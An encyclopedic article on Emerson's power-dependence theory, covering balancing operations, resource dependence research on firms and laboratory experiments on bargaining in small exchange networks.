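# Power-dependence theory and positional power in exchange networks

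## What does it mean for power to lie in a position?

Power-dependence theory is a sociological theory that holds that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. An employer has more power over a worker who would struggle to find another job than over one with three other offers. The theory developed within social exchange theory, a tradition that treats much of social life as an exchange of things people value, including advice, company and approval as well as money and goods. Emerson (1962) first stated the theory in *Power-Dependence Relations*, and since the 1970s sociologists have tested it in the laboratory by having people bargain from assigned positions in a small network. Related ideas now appear in research on the world economy, where one state may control something that others cannot replace, and on people's reliance on AI systems.

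### Power over whom?

Emerson began by criticizing how people, including sociologists, speak of power as an attribute of a person or group. A researcher who thinks this way will go into a town, ask who the power holders are, rank them, and call the ranking the town's power structure. Emerson doubted that such a ranking represents a structure at all. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so "X has power" is meaningless until the speaker adds over whom.

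Power relations are also often intransitive, so people can't always be ranked from most to least powerful. For example, a bank manager may be able to dictate terms to a shopkeeper who needs a loan, and the shopkeeper may be able to do the same to a teenage assistant who needs the job, but the assistant is the manager's daughter and gets her way with the manager at home.

Emerson held that power is "a property of the social relation" rather than of a person. Power resembles debt in this respect, since a creditor must have a debtor and may owe money to someone else. He concluded that personal traits, skills and possessions have no place in a general theory of power, because what counts in one relation may count for nothing in another. Wealth seems hard to fit into this view, since it appears to help in nearly every relation. Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, gave wealth a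 larger role. Someone with money can offer an inducement to almost anybody, and so need not depend on any one supplier, although money does not buy love or fame. The two views are closer than they seem, because wealth gives power over people who want money and cannot easily get it elsewhere, which depends on them as much as on the rich.

Power lies in a position when it comes from a person's place in a pattern of relations, a place that someone else could fill. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns choosing the game. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know only one of them. Emerson expected the habit of taking turns to decay because one of the original pair now has an alternative playmate, though neither has become cleverer or stronger. Blau gives the examples of the only firm in town with jobs and the only child on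 the block with a bicycle. If the firm's owner sells it, the buyer also acquires the advantage.

Hasenour and Harrell's survey of the field, *Exchange and Power*, still describes power as a feature of relations, shaped by actors' positions in a wider network, rather than a fixed possession.

### Where the theory came from

Several people developed similar ideas within about five years. In *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley argued that people weigh a relationship against the rewards they could get elsewhere. *Comparison processes in social exchange networks* (2010) treats that comparison as fundamental to exchange theories of power. Thibaut and Kelley also described a second, more general standard that determines how satisfied people are, so someone can dislike a job but stay because they have nowhere better to go. George Homans, in *Social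 Behavior* (1961), used principles from behaviourist psychology to explain conduct by the rewards and punishments that follow it. Emerson acknowledged the first book for its similar emphasis on dependence and the second for its account of fairness, which he thought closely related to the strain in lopsided relations. Blau then adopted and revised Emerson's scheme, and extended the analysis of exchange from small groups to classes, parties and governments. In *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of the experiments, Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel contrast Homans's backward-looking actors, who repeat what has been rewarded, with Blau's forward-looking ones, who act for rewards they expect. On their reading, Emerson combined the two approaches in 1972 and so moved attention from the single pair to the network.

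### The basic terms

An *actor* is any party to a relation. Emerson applied the term to persons and groups, so a family negotiating with a landlord counts as one actor. Later writers also apply it to firms, states and AI systems.

In an *exchange*, each actor provides something the other values. Blau distinguished exchanges with agreed terms from exchanges of favours. The buyer of a house agrees to pay 30,000 dollars under a contract that sets out what each side owes. The host of a dinner party expects an invitation in return some day but can hardly bargain over the menu. Because nobody can enforce the return of a favour, exchanges of favours tend to start small and grow as trust grows. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a similar division in the experimental literature. In negotiated exchange the parties agree on binding terms, while in reciprocal exchange each gives without knowing whether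 the other will give anything back. Most of the bargaining experiments use negotiated exchange.

*Dependence* is how much an actor would lose if another actor withheld what it supplies. In Emerson's account, dependence increases with how much the actor wants the thing and decreases with how easily the actor could get it elsewhere. A home builder depends more on a lender if he badly wants the house, and less if other lenders have capital to offer.

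Blau described the second part as the gap between what a supplier provides and what the next-best alternative would provide. Suppose a job is worth 3,000 dollars a month to a worker, all things considered, and the best other job available would be worth 2,600. The worker's *outside option*, meaning the best result available without the present employer, is 2,600 dollars, and the gap is 400. Emerson insisted that the costs of an alternative count too. If the other job adds 150 dollars in travel, the outside option drops to 2,450 and the gap widens to 550. The employer can cut pay or assign unpleasant duties up to roughly that amount and still keep the worker. But Blau noticed that each such change narrows the gap, because it makes other jobs more attractive by comparison.

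Power here depends on the worker's alternatives. AI researchers usually measure power instead by the options open to the powerful agent itself, meaning the range of outcomes or goals it can reach, as in the measures called POWER and empowerment. The two approaches may give different answers. A system that can only supply a service or stop supplying it has few options, but it may still have a great deal of power over people who have no other source.

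An *exchange network* consists of actors with opportunities to exchange, where what happens in one relation affects another. Two relations have a *negative connection* if exchange in one rules out or reduces exchange in the other, as when two friends invite someone for the same Saturday evening. They have a *positive connection* if exchange in one requires or promotes exchange in the other. For example, a parent may pay a childminder out of wages and be unable to work without the childminder. *Social Exchange Theory* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, illustrates both types with suppliers. A firm that gets its parts from one vendor does not need the same parts from a second, so the connection is negative. If the firm uses what it gets from one supplier to obtain goods from another, the connection is positive. Neuhofer and colleagues use a weaker condition, calling a network positively connected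 if an actor may deal with several partners in the same round. Such relations are independent, but they need not help each other.

*Structural power* is the influence a position makes possible, and *power use* is the advantage an actor actually takes. The child with the only bicycle holds the same position whether they charge three sweets a ride or lend it to anyone who asks. This is why Emerson defined power as a potential, which becomes visible only when one actor makes a demand that the other would rather refuse. Blau distinguished potential from actual power differently. For him, employers who might offer a worker a better job have only potential power over that worker, while the present employer has actual power because the worker has come to count on a salary that only this employer can take away.

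In experiments, researchers observe power use directly, usually as the share of points an actor takes, but they have to infer structural power. A modest share may come from a weak position or from a strong one whose occupant does not demand more.

Emerson and Blau also disagreed about relations in which each side needs the other equally. Blau wrote, "Interdependence and mutual influence of equal strength indicate lack of power". Emerson thought that power in such a relation may be very strong in both directions. Two inseparable friends, for example, can each get the other to do things that a casual acquaintance never could. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Blau reserves "power" for what remains after subtracting the other side's influence, and Emerson calls this remainder *power advantage*. The distinction still matters for interpreting experiments, because two actors who cannot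 manage without each other may divide a prize evenly, and so may two who hardly care whether they deal. An even split therefore shows that neither has the advantage, but not how much each could get the other to do.

### Three small networks

Much of the experimental work starts from a design that Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues published in 1983. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, it became the standard design for negotiated exchange. People occupy positions in a network, and each pair connected by a line can divide a pool of points, which the experimenters typically convert into money at the end. Borch and Girard, in *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks*, use a pool of 24, a common figure. The two actors on a line exchange offers until they agree or time runs out, and if they don't agree, neither earns anything from that line. Each actor may make only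 one deal per round, so a deal with one neighbour rules out a deal with another until the next round. Connections of this kind are called negative.

The experimenters assign people to positions at random, and each person keeps the same position throughout. Over enough groups, stubborn and soft bargainers should therefore turn up about equally often in every position. If people in one position regularly earn more than people in another, personality is a poor explanation for the difference.

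The smallest network of interest is a line of three:

end – middle – end

Each of the two lines has a pool of 24 points, but the middle actor can use only one pool in a round, so one end makes a deal and the other gets nothing. Most people will guess that the middle does best. It is harder to guess whether, after twenty or thirty rounds, the middle will be taking 13 of the 24 points, 18, or nearly all of them.

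Add one more position and the picture changes:

A – B – C – D

In the line of four, A-B-C-D, everyone can make a deal in the same round if A deals with B and C deals with D, and the four then share 48 points. If B and C deal with each other instead, A and D get nothing and the group earns only 24. B has two possible partners and A has one, just like the middle and end actors in the line of three. C's position is equivalent to B's, and D's to A's. Should B therefore do as well as the middle actor in the line of three?

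The third network has five positions:

F – E – D – E – F

In the line F-E-D-E-F, positions with the same letter are equivalent. Five actors cannot all pair off, so at least one must go without a deal in every round. Borch and Girard list the ways two deals can fit into the line. Either both Es deal with their Fs, which leaves out D, or one E deals with D and the other with its own F, which leaves out the remaining F. An observer who judges power by the number of possible partners will rank D and the Es equally, with two each, and the Fs below them, with one. An observer who judges it by centrality will choose D, which is the fewest steps from everyone else. Which of the three positions earns the most?

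## How does dependence give power, and what can the weaker party do?

In Emerson's theory, the more an actor would lose if a deal with a partner fell through, the more power that partner has over it. Counting the actor's possible partners, or its steps to everyone else in the network, doesn't measure that loss.

Emerson wrote A's dependence on B as Dab. He called it "directly proportional" to how much A wants what B can provide and "inversely proportional" to its availability elsewhere. This suggests a formula, but he specified only the direction of each effect and left it to experiment to discover how the two combine. The theory therefore implies that a home builder depends more on his lender after a rival bank closes. It does not determine whether he is more dependent on a lender than a neighbour who wants a house twice as badly and has three banks to choose from.

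A's power over B, written Pab, is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. The resistance need not concern the thing B needs from A. Someone who relies on a companion for love and respect, for instance, may follow that companion into crime. Emerson then joined the two ideas in a pair of equations:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

A's power over B (Pab) equals B's dependence on A (Dba), and B's power over A (Pba) equals A's dependence on B (Dab). The two powers can vary independently, so A can gain power without B losing any. A's power advantage is Pab − Pba, and the *cohesion* of the relation is the average of the two dependences, (Dab + Dba)/2.

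Suppose dependence runs from 1 to 10. Two inseparable friends might each depend on the other at 9, and two casual acquaintances at 2. The power advantage is zero in both pairs, but the friends' cohesion is 9 and the acquaintances' is 2. Emerson's example of high cohesion was Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, who committed a murder together in 1924. He suggested that two people so closely bound might both be "controlled by the relation itself".

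### Giving in at less cost

Emerson thought unequal dependence was unstable because the stronger party discovers its advantage and makes demands, which push the weaker party to look for relief. Some kinds of relief leave the weaker party just as dependent as before.

Emerson illustrated this with a young woman who badly wants to date and has had a puritanical upbringing. The man who occasionally takes her out also sees other women, and he begins to make sexual advances. She may revise her moral views so that going along with him troubles her less. Emerson called this *cost reduction*, a change in the weaker party's values that makes a demand less painful to meet. But she still wants his company as much as before and has no one else to turn to, so he can make new demands. If she instead loses interest in dating and turns to a career, his power declines, so only this second change is a *balancing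 operation*.

The distinction between cost reduction and balancing is clear in theory but harder to apply. Emerson cited the submissiveness of people in low social castes as a likely case of cost reduction, and a few pages later cited their lowered aspirations as a case of balancing. An observer who sees only that someone has stopped complaining can't tell which has happened without knowing whether the next unwelcome demand would succeed.

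### Four ways to restore balance

Each actor's dependence on the other has two determinants, so four quantities could change. If B is the weaker party, the relation moves towards balance when B wants less of what A offers, B finds other sources, A wants more of what B offers, or A loses other sources. Emerson worked through all four with the children from the earlier example, where A has befriended the newcomer, C, and so has two playmates to B's one.

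B may become less interested in playing with others. Emerson called this withdrawal and expected it when circumstances block the other three operations.

B may instead find someone else to play with. If B and C each befriend a further child, the result is a line of five with A in the middle, the same shape as F-E-D-E-F above. Emerson reckoned that this balances some of the relations but not the whole network, because A, B and C now have two playmates each while the newcomers at the ends have one. He treats all playmates as equally good alternatives, although a newcomer with nowhere else to go may be easier to get along with than A. If B and C befriend each other instead, the network becomes a triangle in which every child has two playmates and all three relations balance. Emerson proposed that power networks tend to close in this way.

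The third operation is to make A want what B offers more. B can flatter A, let A be captain, or otherwise make the friendship more rewarding, so that A would miss it. Emerson called this giving status. He pointed out that the giver loses little by giving prestige and that many recipients value it highly.

In the fourth, B and C form a coalition. They tell A that they will only play together, on terms they have both agreed to. A can no longer turn from one to the other, because they now act as a single party with no substitute.

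Emerson insisted that a coalition differs from a closed triangle, even though B and C have become friends in both. In the triangle, B and C play with each other while A is elsewhere, so each needs A less. If they form a coalition instead, they deal with A as one actor, and A needs them more. Workers in a one-factory town face the same choice. A second factory would reduce their dependence on the first, while a union would increase the first factory's dependence on them.

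In Emerson's account, a group's norms are the demands that all the other members would back, as a coalition, against anyone who broke them, and authority is power that such a coalition has granted and limited. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the same colleagues would side with the professor.

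The first two operations lower cohesion because they reduce the weaker party's dependence, while status and coalition raise cohesion because they increase the stronger party's dependence. Emerson did not dwell on this, but the difference appears in a table of invented figures he used to explain how ranks form within a group.

Emerson assumed that the group's five members all start out caring equally about belonging, and that the members it values most could easily join other groups. The most valued member therefore needs the group least.

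| Member | Group's dependence on member | Member's dependence at the start | After the group gives status | After low-ranking members withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The group's power advantage over a member is the member's dependence minus the group's. At the start it is −4 for A and −2 for B, so the group has little hold over the two members it depends on most. The group gives A and B status, which they could not count on elsewhere, and their dependence on the group rises to 5 and 4. The group still has an advantage of 2 over D and 4 over E. D and E then lose interest in the group until their dependence falls to 2 and 1, and every relation is balanced.

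Cohesion starts at 3 in all five relations. After balancing, it ranges from 5 for A down to 1 for E, so the core members are committed and those at the fringe hardly care.

Emerson expected only groups with little turnover to reach the last column. Where newcomers keep arriving at the bottom, the middle stage may last indefinitely, with both the highest and the lowest members depending heavily on the group. He reported high conformity at both extremes in such groups but gave no figures.

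### Is Pab = Dba a definition or a finding?

Emerson called the equation a premise. Davis and Cobb (2009) summarize his account in *Resource Dependence Theory* by calling power and dependence "simply the obverse of each other". If that is all the equation means, no observation could count against it.

Emerson defined power and dependence separately. B's dependence on A concerns what B wants and where else B could get it, while A's power over B concerns how much resistance A could overcome. A researcher can change B's dependence, for example by giving B a better outside offer, and see what happens to A's power. On this reading, Emerson's equation of A's power with B's dependence is a hypothesis and might be false.

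The evidence for power-dependence theory is mixed. *Power Processes in Bargaining* (Lawler 1992) reviews experiments by Lawler and Samuel Bacharach on both determinants of dependence. When they made people's alternatives worse, people conceded more, as the theory predicts. When they put more money at stake, the results departed from the theory. Bargainers who cared more about the outcome tried harder to overcome the opponent's power, for example by conceding less.

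A defender of Emerson can reply that power is only a potential, so the higher stakes did give the opponent more power, but the bargainers resisted its use. This is a fair reading of his definition, but it would protect the equation from almost any result of this kind. Emerson made the equation even harder to test by allowing that different measures of the same concept need not agree within one study. The theory's claims about alternatives have better support than its claims about wants, and most later experiments vary the alternatives.

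### Threats and punishment

Coercion stretches Emerson's notion of dependence, because a mugger's victim wants nothing that the mugger supplies. One can say that the victim depends on the mugger for safety, but the victim was safe until the mugger turned up. Emerson nonetheless believed that his notion covered most, if not all, of the forms of power in a well-known list by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, which includes coercion.

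Lawler distinguishes the losses an actor can impose by withholding a benefit from those it can impose by punishing. When an actor withholds a benefit, the other party loses at most the difference between the present relation and the next-best one, whereas punishment can destroy things that were never part of the bargain.

Emerson's own definition later became broad enough to cover both. In a 1972 chapter that extended the theory to exchange networks, he defined power as the "potential cost" that one party can impose on another. Dependence limits how much punishment the weaker party will bear before leaving. Suppose a supplier earns 100 from its present customer and could earn 70 from another. The customer can inflict up to 30 in damage before the supplier does better by leaving, and any damage brings that point closer. This is why Emerson remarked that "to use power is to lose it". The remark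 also fits Blau's employer, whose pay cuts make other jobs more attractive.

The limit holds only if the supplier can escape. If the punisher can pursue a supplier who leaves, power depends on how much harm the punisher can do. Neither of Emerson's two determinants measures this, unless freedom from harm counts as a benefit the punisher provides. Lawler allows that a broader theory might cover both forms of power, but he treats them separately in his own work because laboratory studies have found that they affect behaviour somewhat differently.

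### Why lopsided relations last

Emerson argued that imbalance sets off changes, but he did not show that they end in balance. He also declined to say in general which of the four operations would occur, since that depends on the conditions of each case. Together these gaps make the theory hard to refute, because if an imbalance shrinks, at least one of the four quantities must have changed, and if it lasts, something must have blocked all four.

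His account also leaves the stronger party mostly passive, though that party has no obvious reason to want balance and often has the means to prevent it. Lawler goes further and argues that balance should be unstable too. A union and an employer with equal power now each have reason to improve their position if they expect to bargain again next year. He complains that after 1972 Emerson and his colleagues neglected such manoeuvres and came to treat balance as the point at which exchange settles.

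Research on firms has done more to identify the conditions that Emerson left open. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that firms depend on other organizations for money, materials, information and legitimacy, and that much of what managers do is try to control that dependence. Their argument became known as *resource dependence theory*. According to *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013), the book took its account of power from Emerson without adding to it, but was more original in treating a firm as subject to conflicting demands from many organizations at once.

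Pfeffer and Salancik also listed ways a dependent firm can respond, which Davis and Cobb order by how much each constrains the firm. The least constraining is to keep several suppliers, which is Emerson's second operation. Joining a trade association resembles his fourth. Firms can also form alliances or joint ventures. They can invite an executive of a powerful supplier onto the board, which gives the supplier a stake in the firm's survival and is close to giving status. The last resort, merging with the supplier, has no exact counterpart among the four operations because it ends the relation by making the two actors one.

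The rule of thumb is to choose the least constraining tactic that will work. This is more specific than anything in Emerson, and it has some support. Drees and Heugens pooled 147 studies in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* and found that firms facing greater dependence formed more alliances, board ties, joint ventures and mergers. When the United States tightened its merger rules, firms turned to alliances and other arrangements that regulators watched less closely.

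Much of the early evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because it comes from comparing whole industries, while the theory is about firms. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that the number of directors shared by competitors varied with how concentrated an industry was. Davis and Cobb point out that American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914. These ties probably appeared in the data because the industry categories were so broad that a paint maker and a perfume maker both counted as chemical firms.

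Giving a supplier a board seat has also proved less attractive than the theory suggests. According to the textbook chapter *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?*, fewer than 5 percent of large American corporations had an executive of a major buyer or supplier on the board by the 1990s. A director who works for a supplier learns things the firm would rather keep from that supplier when negotiating prices.

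The same chapter describes a study by Wayne Baker (1990) that bears on why imbalance lasts, since the companies that least needed other banks found them most easily. At the time, American companies were loosening their traditional ties to a main investment bank. Powerful companies cultivated several banks, while weaker ones had to keep their strong tie to one.

A firm may also respond when others reduce its alternatives. If two advertising agencies that serve the same client merge, the client can no longer play one off against the other, much as A can no longer choose between B and C once they form a coalition. Rogan and Greve (2013), in *Resource dependence dynamics*, predicted that shared clients would withdraw from the merged agency, depending partly on their alternatives, and found that such mergers did provoke reactions from shared clients. Denying the other side alternatives, Emerson's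 fourth operation, may therefore prompt it to look for new ones, which is his second.

### Imbalance and mutual dependence

Pfeffer and Salancik wrote of "interdependence" without always separating how unequal a relation is from how much the two sides need each other. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, argued that this had muddled the evidence, and they returned to the two quantities Emerson had called power advantage and cohesion. According to Wu et al., they measured imbalance as the ratio of the stronger party's power to the weaker's, whereas Emerson had used the difference. For example, powers of 9 and 8 have the same difference as powers of 2 and 1, but their ratio is 1.125 rather than 2.

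Casciaro and Piskorski then examined mergers in the United States between 1985 and 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely and imbalance made them less likely. A weaker firm has good reason to absorb a supplier that can dictate terms to it, but the supplier profits from the current arrangement and has little reason to agree. If both firms suffer from relying on each other, both may want to merge.

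Drees and Heugens found that imbalance and mutual dependence were each associated with more ties between firms. This seems to conflict with the previous point, but they counted alliances and board ties as well as mergers. A firm that cannot buy a dominant supplier may form an alliance with it instead.

Imbalance can hurt the stronger party too. In a later article, Piskorski and Casciaro argued that unequal partners quarrel over fairness and so trade less often, and that the losses grow faster as mutual dependence rises. In a hypothetical case, two equal partners might produce a surplus of 100 and keep 50 each, while two unequal partners produce only 60. If the stronger partner takes 70 percent of that, it gets 42, which is less than it would get in the equal partnership. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 through 1992 supported the prediction.

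Gulati and Sytch (2007) found something similar among the suppliers of two American car makers. The manufacturers did better when they and a supplier depended heavily on each other, partly because the two firms worked together more closely and exchanged better information. The manufacturers did worse when the supplier was more dependent, although the industry's usual advice had been to keep suppliers weak and play them off against one another. The study covered only two manufacturers, which limits how far its findings generalize, and it measured how well a relationship performed for the buyer, not the buyer's share of the gains.

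Lawler's experiments show more directly how mutual dependence affects bargaining. He calls the sum Pab + Pba *total power*, which is twice Emerson's cohesion. Two people, each representing an imaginary group, exchanged offers over several rounds without knowing what any settlement was worth to the other. The researchers varied how good a deal each could expect from someone else. When both had poor alternatives, the pairs conceded more and usually reached agreement, in 75 and 63 percent of cases in two of the conditions he cites. When both had good alternatives, agreement rates in the corresponding conditions were 13 and 19 percent. Some of that gap can be explained without a theory of conciliation, since a person with a good offer elsewhere loses little by walking away.

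Equality had a less consistent effect. Early experiments found more agreement between equals, but a later one, which also let people punish each other, found this only when the two were equal in both dependence and ability to punish, and depended heavily on each other.

The weaker party's choice of remedy affects the balance of power and, in Lawler's view, how easily disputes are settled. Suppose a union builds up its strike fund and the employer builds up its stock of finished goods, so that each needs the other less. If they keep pace, neither gains an advantage, but total dependence falls and he expects their next dispute to be harder to settle. If each instead makes itself harder for the other to replace, he expects the pressure to settle to increase.

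## What happens when people bargain in laboratory networks?

In laboratory experiments, the middle actor in a line of three gets about 23 of the 24 points. The middle actors in a line of four get only about 14 when they trade with the actors at the ends, although each also has two possible partners. The procedure is nearly the same in both cases, so the extra position must account for most of the difference.

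### Running the experiment

*The South Carolina Network Exchange Datasets* (Skvoretz, 2016) describes how a university laboratory ran these experiments between 1989 and 1998. Undergraduates who did not know each other sat in separate rooms and communicated only through a computer. They read the instructions, practised in a simple network against a crude computer program, and then took their assigned positions. The experimenter told them to earn as many points as they could.

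A round lasts three to five minutes. An offer states how many of the 24 points the sender would keep, and the receiver can accept it, reject it or make a counteroffer. In the earlier runs, the sender then had to confirm the deal, but after August 1996 acceptance alone closed it. The round ends early if no further deal is possible.

The computer records the time of every move. In a four-actor line network run in February 1994, both end actors demanded more than half the pool within four seconds, asking for 16 and 15 points. A middle actor responded by asking for 22, then raised the demand to 23 about four seconds later. Researchers usually average the later rounds because opening demands like these are a poor guide to position.

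Under *full information*, a chart beside the screen shows the whole network and who holds each position. Under *restricted information*, the experimenter may hide the network's shape, the subject's own position or other people's profits. People who can see the whole network may recognize an advantage sooner, but they may object to a lopsided split if they also see everyone's earnings.

The laboratory in South Carolina also changed the practice of keeping each person in one position. *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory* (Emanuelson, 2005) analysed experiments in which people usually rotated until each had occupied every position. Rotation controls for personality more directly than random assignment does, because the same stubborn bargainer is at the end of the line in one period and in the middle in another. It also gives everyone a similar chance to earn money.

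In a simpler classroom version, Sheldon (*Network Exchange Theory*, 2015) had students negotiate over one dollar per line for about ten minutes and compare their average earnings.

### Better partners and more partners

Cook and Emerson (1978) studied networks of four people in which everyone had the same number of possible partners. Neuhofer and colleagues explain that only the value of the deals varied. In the balanced network all deals were worth the same, while in the unbalanced one the deals with a central person were worth more than the others. The difference between the central person's earnings and everyone else's shrank to a very low level in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one. (The study also produced findings on fairness and loyalty to partners.)

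The three outer people in the unbalanced network had only poor substitutes for a deal with the central person, so in Emerson's terms they depended on that person more. An observer who counted partners would have expected no difference in either network.

Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi (1983) studied a network of five positions, F-E-D-E-F. Each line between neighbours was worth 24 points, and the researchers added some lines worth only 8. These extra lines were a poor alternative, since even keeping all 8 points was worse than getting 9 from a 24-point deal. The researchers did not tell subjects how many points were being divided, the shape of the network or their own place in it, in order to limit the effect of any preference for equal shares.

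They also ran a computer simulation of the same network. The partners' shares below are what remains of the 24 points.

| Deal | E's share, people | Partner's share, people | E's share, simulation | Partner's share, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E with D | 13.97 | 10.03 | 16.96 | 7.04 |
| E with F | 15.43 | 8.57 | 17.94 | 6.06 |

The Es did best, although D is the fewest steps from everyone else. If D asks for too much, an E can turn to its own F, which has no other 24-point partner. D can turn to the other E, but that E also has its own F. D therefore competes with the Fs for deals with the Es, and one of the three misses out on a 24-point deal in every round. D probably earns a little more than the Fs because it can try both Es.

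This result refuted the guess that the most central position has the most power, at least where each actor can make only one deal. It also counted against judging power by the number of 24-point partners, because D and each E have two. D gained little from being close to everyone because the people closest to it could easily do without it.

Borch and Girard later recorded a larger advantage for the Es in a five-position line without the extra 8-point lines. The Es took an average of 17.5 points in the first deal of a round. But subjects in that experiment had full information, which may also have contributed to the larger advantage.

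### Strong and weak power

Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton (1988) developed a rival to Emerson's theory. According to Centrality Zoo's *Graph-theoretic power index (GPI)*, they treated power as an unobservable, structurally determined potential to obtain relatively favourable amounts of resources. This definition refers to structural power rather than power use. Their index is based on the idea that an actor gains from having partners and loses when those partners have other partners.

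In 1993 Markovsky, Willer and colleagues introduced a distinction between strong-power and weak-power networks. Emanuelson defines a *strong-power network* as having only two types of position. High-power positions never go without a deal. Low-power positions connect only to high-power ones, and at least one of them must go without a deal in every round. The line of three meets this definition, and its middle actor can refuse either end without risk.

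In an *equal-power network*, everyone has the same chance of making a deal. Emerson's triangle of three children is an example if each child can play with only one other at a time. One child stays home each afternoon, but all three are equally likely to be left out.

The remaining networks in which someone may go without a deal are *weak-power networks*, such as the line of four, A-B-C-D. Across eight sessions, Emanuelson found that the middle actors averaged 13.58 points in their deals with the ends. B can threaten to leave A and deal with C, but C is as well placed as B and has little reason to accept less than half. B can therefore expect only about 12 points from C, so A needs to offer only slightly more. Leaving A is also risky for B, because C may make a deal with D first and leave B with only A.

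The ends of the two lines also differ in how often they are left without a deal. In the line of three, one end is left out every round, so each can expect to earn nothing in half the rounds. In the line of four, the ends are left out only when B and C deal with each other. If B and C each approached their two neighbours equally often, they would choose each other one time in four.

Structural power can also change within a round. Once A and B have made a deal, C and D can deal only with each other, and Borch and Girard found that the remaining middle actor's average fell from 14.1 points to 12.5. The change was larger in the line of five. If one E makes a deal with its F, the other E becomes the middle of a line of three, with D and the remaining F competing for it, and it averaged 18.8 points. If D deals with one E, the other E can deal only with its F, and it averaged 13.9. The drop from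 the first-deal average to 13.9 was statistically significant.

These changes may explain why the Es in the line of five take about 18 points rather than 23, even though the network meets the definition of strong power. Borch and Girard call it "semi-strong". An F who holds out for a better offer may benefit if D deals with the other E, because F's own E then has no other partner. An end in the line of three has no such chance, because a deal between the middle and the other end leaves it without a partner.

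### How exclusion raises offers

Suppose three people bargain in a line, and in the first deal the middle person and one end person split 24 points evenly. The other end person earns nothing, so in the next round they offer the middle person 13. The middle person accepts, and the end person who is now left out offers 14. If each excluded person offers one point more than the last deal, the middle person reaches 23 points in the twelfth round. The bidding stops there because an end person who gave up the last point would earn nothing, the same as without a deal.

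In power-dependence terms, the middle actor's outside option is the rival end's offer, so each bid makes the middle less dependent on both ends. Emanuelson (2013), in *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*, describes the same process as a reduction in what an actor loses by failing to agree. The middle actor only has to take the better offer, and can do so without threatening anyone or knowing the shape of the network.

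The bidding soon stops in the line of four. If B and C deal with each other, A and D earn nothing and raise their offers. Once A and D offer somewhat more than half, B and C prefer to deal with them. All four then have partners, so neither A nor D has a reason to bid higher. If A and D lower their offers, B and C can return to each other, which starts the bidding again.

In *Exchange Networks*, Bonacich (2011) built a simulation on two rules. An actor who fails to make a deal in one round offers more in the next, and an actor who makes a deal offers less. The user can set one actor's offers and watch how the others respond.

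People follow these rules only approximately. Skvoretz and Zhang (1997), in *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks*, tested the rules in five networks and found that subjects generally reacted in the expected directions. But the reactions to making a deal and to missing out differed in size, and both depended on experience. Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky (1997), in *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, found that people lowered their demands more after missing out than they raised them after a deal. This suggests that people in strong positions benefit mainly because those who depend on them make concessions.

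### When an actor makes several deals

All the results so far come from networks in which each actor can make only one deal per round. In *Connection and power in centralized exchange networks*, Patton and Willer (1990) described what changes when a central actor may make several deals, or must make several to benefit from any. They distinguished *exclusion*, where the actor has more possible partners than it can use, from *inclusion*, where one deal is worthless without another. They called the connection *null* if the actor can deal with all its partners and profits from each deal separately. The looser definition of a positive connection used by Neuhofer and colleagues includes this case.

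Emanuelson (2013) illustrates inclusion with a film director who cannot complete a film without hiring three actors. The director and the first actor negotiate as equals, because neither has gained anything yet. In the second negotiation, the director could lose the gains from the first deal if the talks fail, while the second actor has nothing comparable to lose. The director is weakest in the last negotiation. Having three partners is therefore a disadvantage when all three are essential. Patton and Willer reported experiments that supported their account of inclusion.

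The table applies Emanuelson's distinctions to a director who knows three suitable actors.

| Most the director can hire | Fewest the film needs | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The director gets nearly everything |
| 3 | 1 | Even splits, as in an isolated pair |
| 3 | 3 | The director is at a disadvantage, most of all in the last deal |
| 3 | 2 | Even splits |
| 2 | 2 | The director gets nearly everything |

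The last two rows show how much one spare partner matters. A director who needs two actors and can hire all three can finish the film without any one of them, so no actor can demand more by threatening to block it. If the director can hire only two, one actor will be left out, so the three compete for the places as the people at the ends do in the line of three.

The order of deals can matter too. Emanuelson describes gatekeepers, such as a doctor whom patients must pay before they can get a medicine. The patient is weakest at the first step, because failing there means losing everything that would follow. With inclusion, the weakness instead grows as earlier gains accumulate.

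### Outside the laboratory

Without random assignment or rotation, it is hard to show that a position caused a difference in earnings. A merchant with many trading partners may have grown rich because of them, or may have attracted them by being rich. Emanuelson notes that researchers have used the theory behind many of these experiments to explain patterns of military aggression in ancient Rome and the exchange of favours among Dutch artisans. But such applications explain outcomes already known, so they are weaker tests of the theory than predictions made before an experiment.

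Defenders of laboratory work argue that experiments test theories, and that the theories, rather than the raw results, then apply elsewhere. This is reasonable where a theory's conditions hold, but it doesn't mean that a dominant buyer will take 23/24 of the gains from every trade, because few buyers face suppliers who have no other customers, can't find any, and must agree within five minutes or earn nothing.

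The standard design also prevents most of Emerson's balancing operations. Dijkstra (2007) points out in *The Effects of Externalities on Partner Choice and Payoffs in Exchange Networks* that the networks are typically static, so a weak actor cannot look for a new partner. Subjects usually cannot bargain as a coalition either. When Cook and Gillmore (1984) allowed coalitions in a three-person network, the two weaker people often formed one, especially when the imbalance was severe. The coalition and the stronger person then divided the profits almost equally. A large advantage in the usual experiment may therefore reflect the weaker party's lack of remedies rather than how such relations generally end up.

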